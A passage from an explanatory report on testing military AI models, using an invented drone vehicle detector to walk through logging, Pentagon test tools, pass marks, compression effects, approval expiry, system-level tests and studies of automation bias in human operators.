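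McFadden (2025) tested this method with ALICE scores in *Competence Measure Enhanced Ensemble Learning Voting Schemes*, published in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA). McFadden also works at the Johns Hopkins laboratory, although she did the study at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Her data came from an American health survey with 253,680 interviews, not from a military source. Two models predicted whether people had diabetes or prediabetes from their survey answers. The first model used ten of each person's answers and the second used five.

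The models agreed on 72,070 of 76,411 test cases, so the choice of voting rule could affect only the other 4,341, or 5.7 percent. When they disagreed, the software ignored any model whose competence score was below its threshold. If both models or neither remained, it followed the more confident one. McFadden reports that this gave higher true positive and true negative rates than always following the more confident model. A simpler alternative would have been to always follow the second model, which was better than the first by both measures.

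McFadden set the thresholds by examining the scores for 5,000 training cases, and chose 0.5 for the first model and 0.2 for the second. The scores in this study worked more like a ranking, with a different scale for each model, than like true probabilities. If they were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.2 would accept an answer with an 80 percent chance of being wrong. She writes that setting thresholds takes an analyst's judgement and that she hopes to automate it. A unit using the method on its drones would have to set new thresholds for every model.

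## Combining the results into a decision to field, restrict or retest

Most of the tests described so far can share a single run of the model over the independent test set if the test program records every answer in enough detail for testers to regroup the answers later.

| Field in the record | Example | Tests that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, clip and flight | Frame 2,114, clip 31, flight 7 | All, to avoid counting one truck many times |
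| Ground truth | One truck, with its box | Performance, calibration, competence |
| Conditions | Woodland, rain, 2,000 m, infrared | Performance, reliability, competence |
| Every box and its score, including those below the threshold | Truck, 0.62 | Performance, calibration |
| Competence score | 0.71 | Competence |
| Times of arrival and answer | 14:02:07.310 and 14:02:07.402 | Throughput |
| Hardware, temperature and power limit | Drone's computer, 45°C, 30 watts | Throughput |
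| Versions and settings | Model 3.2, 8-bit, threshold 0.5 | All |

The log takes up little space. A four-hour flight at ten frames a second has 144,000 frames, so 45 flights at one kilobyte a frame fill about 6.5 gigabytes.

Testers can also use the log to answer questions that they can't answer from separate tests. Suppose one report shows that the model found 900 of 1,000 vehicles, and another shows that it answered too late for 30 of the 1,000. The number found in time could be anywhere from 870, if the model found all 30 late ones, to 900, if it missed them all. Because the log records both results for each vehicle, testers can count how many the model found in time.

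Repeatability and load tests still need runs of their own.

Logging is easiest if the programme asks for it early. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, include it in a checklist of requirements to write before development, along with hardware limits and a procedure for swapping the model. If nobody has defined the hardware limits, they advise testers to run the hardware until it fails. If there is no swapping procedure, they advise testers to ask for a demonstration during live testing.

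### The Pentagon's test software

The CDAO's main effort to supply common tools is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). The office asked companies for prototypes on 21 November 2022 (Bennet, *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*, 2022). As of February 2024, JATIC covered only the testing of models, and initially only image classification and object detection (CDAO, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, 2024). This scope suits the drone's detector but not a language model.

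The same briefing lists 11 tools, five of which were existing open-source projects. Some attack a model or alter its input images. Others split datasets, look for wrong labels, highlight the parts of an image that influenced an answer, or turn results into slides. Throughput, calibration and competence appear in none of the 11 descriptions, although all three were on Elliott's 2022 slide. For organisations without their own machine-learning infrastructure, the CDAO offered RAVEN, a platform that runs test workflows and tracks models and experiments.

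*Welcome to MAITE's documentation!* (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2025) describes a free Python library, Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering (MAITE), that gives test tools a common interface. MAITE represents each test item as an input, a target (the ground truth) and metadata, which can hold conditions such as weather. A team also has to record the time and hardware for each answer. MAITE has a common format for metrics too, so a team could write its own calibration measure and use it on models from several suppliers. The laboratory says one aim of the library is to make tests easy to reproduce for later updates and audits.

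Kitware's *JATIC Interoperability* describes how to use MAITE with the company's Natural Robustness Toolkit, which simulates realistic image defects. Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract that November for the second phase of its JATIC work. In *CDAO JATIC*, the company says this phase would help move the tools into more operational environments and increase their use across the department, which suggests that few programmes were using them at the time. The CDAO's testing page still listed JATIC in July 2026 but gave no number of users.

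In the 2022 briefing, Elliott presented two older tools as existing capabilities, but neither appears in the 2024 list. Themis, built by MORSE Corp, is a test harness, which is software that feeds inputs to a model and collects its answers. Suppliers can submit a model in a standard format without revealing how it works. VORTEX, the Johns Hopkins laboratory's tool for streaming video, lets testers add their own processing steps. Elliott said that VORTEX had already supported several military video programmes.

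The Defense Innovation Unit sought a more ambitious harness in March 2026. According to Peck, it should audit agents safely, run automated attacks, and simulate poor networks reproducibly. It should also compare the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Proposals were due by 24 March. The notice describes what the government wanted to buy and isn't evidence that such a harness exists.

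### The detector's results

The developer of the invented vehicle detector has recalibrated the original model's scores, and testers have run the model on 1,000 independent vehicles. On the drone's computer at 45°C, however, it takes 110 milliseconds a frame and can't keep up with the camera, so the developer compresses it to 8-bit numbers.

| Test | Pass mark | Original model | Compressed model |
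|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | At least 85 percent | 90 percent | 88 percent |
| False alerts an hour | At most 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Frames a second at 45°C | At least 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Four-hour flights without a failure | 45 of 45 | Not run | 45 of 45 |
| Calibration error | At most 5 points | 4 points | 9 points; 3 after recalibration |
| Warnings on unfamiliar clips | At least 80 percent | 65 percent | 58 percent; 64 after refitting |
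| Warnings on familiar clips | At most 5 percent | 5 percent | 7 percent; 5 after refitting |

Compression lowered recall by only two percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the new figure runs from 85.8 to 89.9 percent, so even its lower end meets the requirement. But rounding the parameters changed the model's raw outputs, and the temperature that the developer had fitted to the old outputs no longer suited the new ones. The calibration error more than doubled, then fell when the developer fitted a new temperature on the validation set.

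The competence estimator had a similar fault. Like ALICE, it measures how far the model's internal numbers for an image are from those for the training images. Compression changed these numbers, so the estimator was comparing the compressed model's numbers for new images with the original model's numbers for the training images. The developer ran the training images through the compressed model and refitted the estimator. This helped, but the estimator still fails to flag more than a third of unfamiliar clips.

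### Why a strong result should not offset a failure

Higher recall can't make up for slow processing, because the mission needs the model to find the truck and to report it in time. Averaging the results would have hidden this problem. If the programme had turned each result into a percentage of its pass mark, the original model would have scored 106 for recall (90 ÷ 85), 143 for false alerts (20 ÷ 14) and 90 for speed (9 ÷ 10). The average is 113, a comfortable pass. But ten frames arrive each second and the computer processes nine. If the software keeps every frame, 3,600 are waiting after an hour and a new alert arrives almost seven minutes late.

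Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose the same principle for whole systems. Before full deployment, a system would have to meet a minimum standard in each of five areas: alignment with commanders' intentions, evidence from testing, governance, data, and the readiness of the users. They would allow exceptions when the need is urgent, if the programme states the shortfall and takes steps to limit the harm. A low score in some areas, however, could stop deployment altogether.

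A pass mark may also be wrong. If the software drops surplus frames, nine a second might be enough, since a truck in view for two seconds would still appear in about 18 processed frames. The programme should test whether nine is enough and, if it is, explain the change and set the new mark before the next independent test. Others can then challenge the reason for the change, whereas an average would hide the failure. The CDAO briefing warns testers that their starting metrics will not be the right ones. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that programme offices keep revising key metrics with testers and operators, because technical measures may not match operational performance.

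### Choosing what to do with the model

The compressed model passes everything except the test of warnings on unfamiliar clips. The programme has several options.

Raising the alert threshold is one option. Suppose that moving it from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts false alerts from 16 to 9 an hour but reduces recall to 81 percent. The model would then fail on recall, and the warnings would be no better. A higher threshold is useful when a model exceeds the recall requirement but raises too many false alerts.

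Sending low-confidence boxes to the analyst has the opposite effect. With 40 vehicles an hour, she now checks about 35 correct alerts and 16 false ones, and has time for nine more. If nine boxes an hour score between 0.4 and 0.5 and one of them contains a vehicle, checking them raises recall by 2.5 points, to about 90 percent. This takes all her spare time, and it doesn't solve the problem either, because the model may be confident and wrong in an unfamiliar place.

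The programme could restrict the model to the conditions it was tested in, approving only flights over desert and woodland, at the tested altitudes and with no snow on the ground. A mission planner would then decide whether the setting is familiar, which the software couldn't do reliably. This works for terrain and season, which the planner knows before take-off, but not for a new camouflage net, which the planner can't foresee.

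The programme should reject the model if the dangerous conditions are unavoidable or impossible to recognise. It should retest if the developer can fix the fault. For snow, that means filming new footage, retraining the model and repeating the full set of tests on fresh data, including at least a few hundred independent vehicles in snow.

For this detector, the best choice is probably to field the compressed model with the restriction while the developer works on a version for snow. That would be a poor choice for a unit that flies over snow half the year, even with the same test results.

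### When the results expire

The approval should list the model version, software, camera, computer, conditions and use it covers. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by CDAO staff, calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unexpected risk. It also calls for programmes to control which version runs where. If three of a unit's ten drones still have the old model, the new results apply only to the other seven.

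Changes to the model or sensor make the old measurements unreliable. Compression hardly changed the detector's recall but worsened its calibration, so testers can't retest only one category and assume the others are unchanged. A camera with a wider lens could have a similar effect by making every truck smaller in the image.

When a model's mission changes, its test measurements may still be valid while the pass marks no longer apply. For example, sixteen false alerts an hour are tolerable when an analyst checks each one, but would be unacceptable if the alerts went straight to a weapon.

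Approval should also have an end date, because the surroundings can change even if nobody changes the system. The drone's programme might set the date at 1 November, before the first snow. To renew the approval, the team would need recent labelled video as well as the old test report.

### From the model to the whole system

Testers can predict the system's result from the model's result and then check the prediction. With the same radio and analyst losses as before, the system should find 0.88 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 67 percent of vehicles, which is above the 60 percent the commander needs.

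The next test plays recorded video through the complete system, with the real radio and analysts, and counts the vehicles that survive each stage.

| Stage | Predicted, of 1,000 vehicles | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Model finds the vehicle | 880 | 880 |
| Alert reaches the analyst | 836 | 820 |
| Analyst acts on it | 669 | 560 |

The system finds only 56 percent and fails. The model is working as expected and the radio loses slightly more than planned, but the analyst acts on 68 percent of the alerts she receives instead of 80. Perhaps convoys produce many alerts at once and she can't check them all before the vehicles leave view. A better model would hardly help, so the team should first try grouping the alerts from each convoy, then repeat the test.

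The test also needs a group of analysts who search the same video without the model. If they find 62 percent, the current system is worse on that measure than analysts working without it, though it may still let one person watch more feeds.

### How people use confidence information

The calculation so far assumes that the analyst causes a fixed loss of 20 percent, but her decisions may depend on how much she trusts the model. She may rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias, or reject its advice despite evidence that the advice is good, which is called algorithm aversion.

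Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

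Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After adjustment for other factors, describing the AI as well tested raised that rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. Participants' background in AI mattered more. In the statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 percent for people with the least background to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

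These figures measure switching, which isn't always a mistake. In practice, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. In this experiment, however, advice described as "well-tested" was wrong as often as the rest.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. For rounds with wrong advice, the statistical model estimates about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

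The cadets were better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the public, but the difference in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the public hardly reacted to the description. This suggests that trained users may pay attention to test reports. The study can't show that training caused the difference, since the cadets chose a military career and took the test three years later than the public.

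Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the first answer already agreed with the advice, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would count as rejecting the AI. The cadets did five easy rounds each, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect about 236 × 5 × 4 ÷ 9 = 524 rounds with advice in total. The paper reports 516, which is close to that total and suggests that few or no rounds were excluded.

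Neither study showed participants a numerical confidence score. Half of the advice participants received was wrong, so the advisers did not resemble a good detector. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Analysts might therefore trust a real detector more than these participants trusted the AI.

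Experts can also combine good information badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although contextual information about the case did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations.

The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make with a calibrated score. Suppose vehicles and sheds are equally common, the analyst thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a shape is a truck, and the model gives 80 percent. If the two judgements used independent evidence, she could multiply the odds, 7:3 and 4:1, to get 28:3, or about 90 percent. But if both rely on the same blurred outline, the true chance may be close to 80 percent.

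Testers should therefore measure the effect of displaying scores before adding them to the analyst's screen. They can assign analysts at random to see alerts with or without scores, using the mix of correct and false alerts expected in service. For example, each group might judge 350 correct alerts and 150 false ones.

| | Correct alerts accepted | False alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without scores | 315 of 350 | 30 of 150 |
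| With scores | 336 of 350 | 45 of 150 |

The scores help analysts keep 21 more vehicles but also lead them to accept 15 more false alerts. If most of the extra false alerts have scores above 0.9, the analysts have probably stopped checking high-scoring boxes. Showing broad bands such as "check carefully" might help, but that needs a test too.

People have died both when operators trusted automated systems too much and when they trusted them too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents with Patriot air defence missiles in 2003, in which three people died. An automated aid made an error, and established practice was to defer to the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024)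 recommends better training, design and procedures, and warns that putting a person in the loop doesn't remove the risk.

### Testing first or learning in use

Browne, of the U.S. Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, argue for thorough testing before fielding. They acknowledge that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties, which take time and money, but say the possible consequences of failure in combat justify the delay. CNAS adds that errors are cheapest to fix early in development.

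The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy favors speed instead, aiming to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. There is a serious argument for this. Test sets can't include next year's vehicles, and a force goes without the benefits of a useful model for every month it stays in a laboratory. Use in service also exposes rare faults. A fault that ruins 1 percent of flights probably won't appear in a 45-flight test, but it has a 95 percent chance of appearing within 300 flights in service.

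Some officials think that better organisation can reduce the conflict. Kapusta and colleagues want AI in service faster than the department has managed before, and blame slow adoption partly on uncertainty about tests and requirements. Separate offices for safety, security and performance may each ask for their own version of the same test. They propose a single structured argument that all the offices can use, but leave the acceptable levels of risk and performance to each programme. Elliott, a co-author, had argued in 2022 that the department did not need to be the fastest and should aim for "fast enough and better".

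In the drone example, the disagreement depends on how many of the vehicles are in snow. Suppose analysts without the model find 50 percent of vehicles, and the repaired system finds 67 percent outside snow but only 27 percent in snow. Fielding it everywhere gains 17 percentage points outside snow and loses 23 in snow, so it finds more vehicles overall only if less than about 43 percent of them are in snow. Restricting it to snow-free ground keeps the gain without the loss, but the programme's managers know to do this only because someone tested the model in snow.

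That calculation gives every miss equal weight and assumes that any mistake is tolerable. Those assumptions are reasonable for a detector whose alerts a person checks, and early use under restrictions makes sense there. They are bad assumptions for a model that selects targets for a weapon, because one error may kill someone before anyone can learn from it.

To learn from the model in use, the unit also has to be prepared to keep logs, regularly label a sample that includes video without alerts, and replace or withdraw the model quickly. CDAO asks organisations on its testing page whether they have clear indicators for retiring a capability. For the drone, the programme could decide before the first flight that if monthly recall is below 80 percent twice, it will ground the detector until the detector passes a new test.
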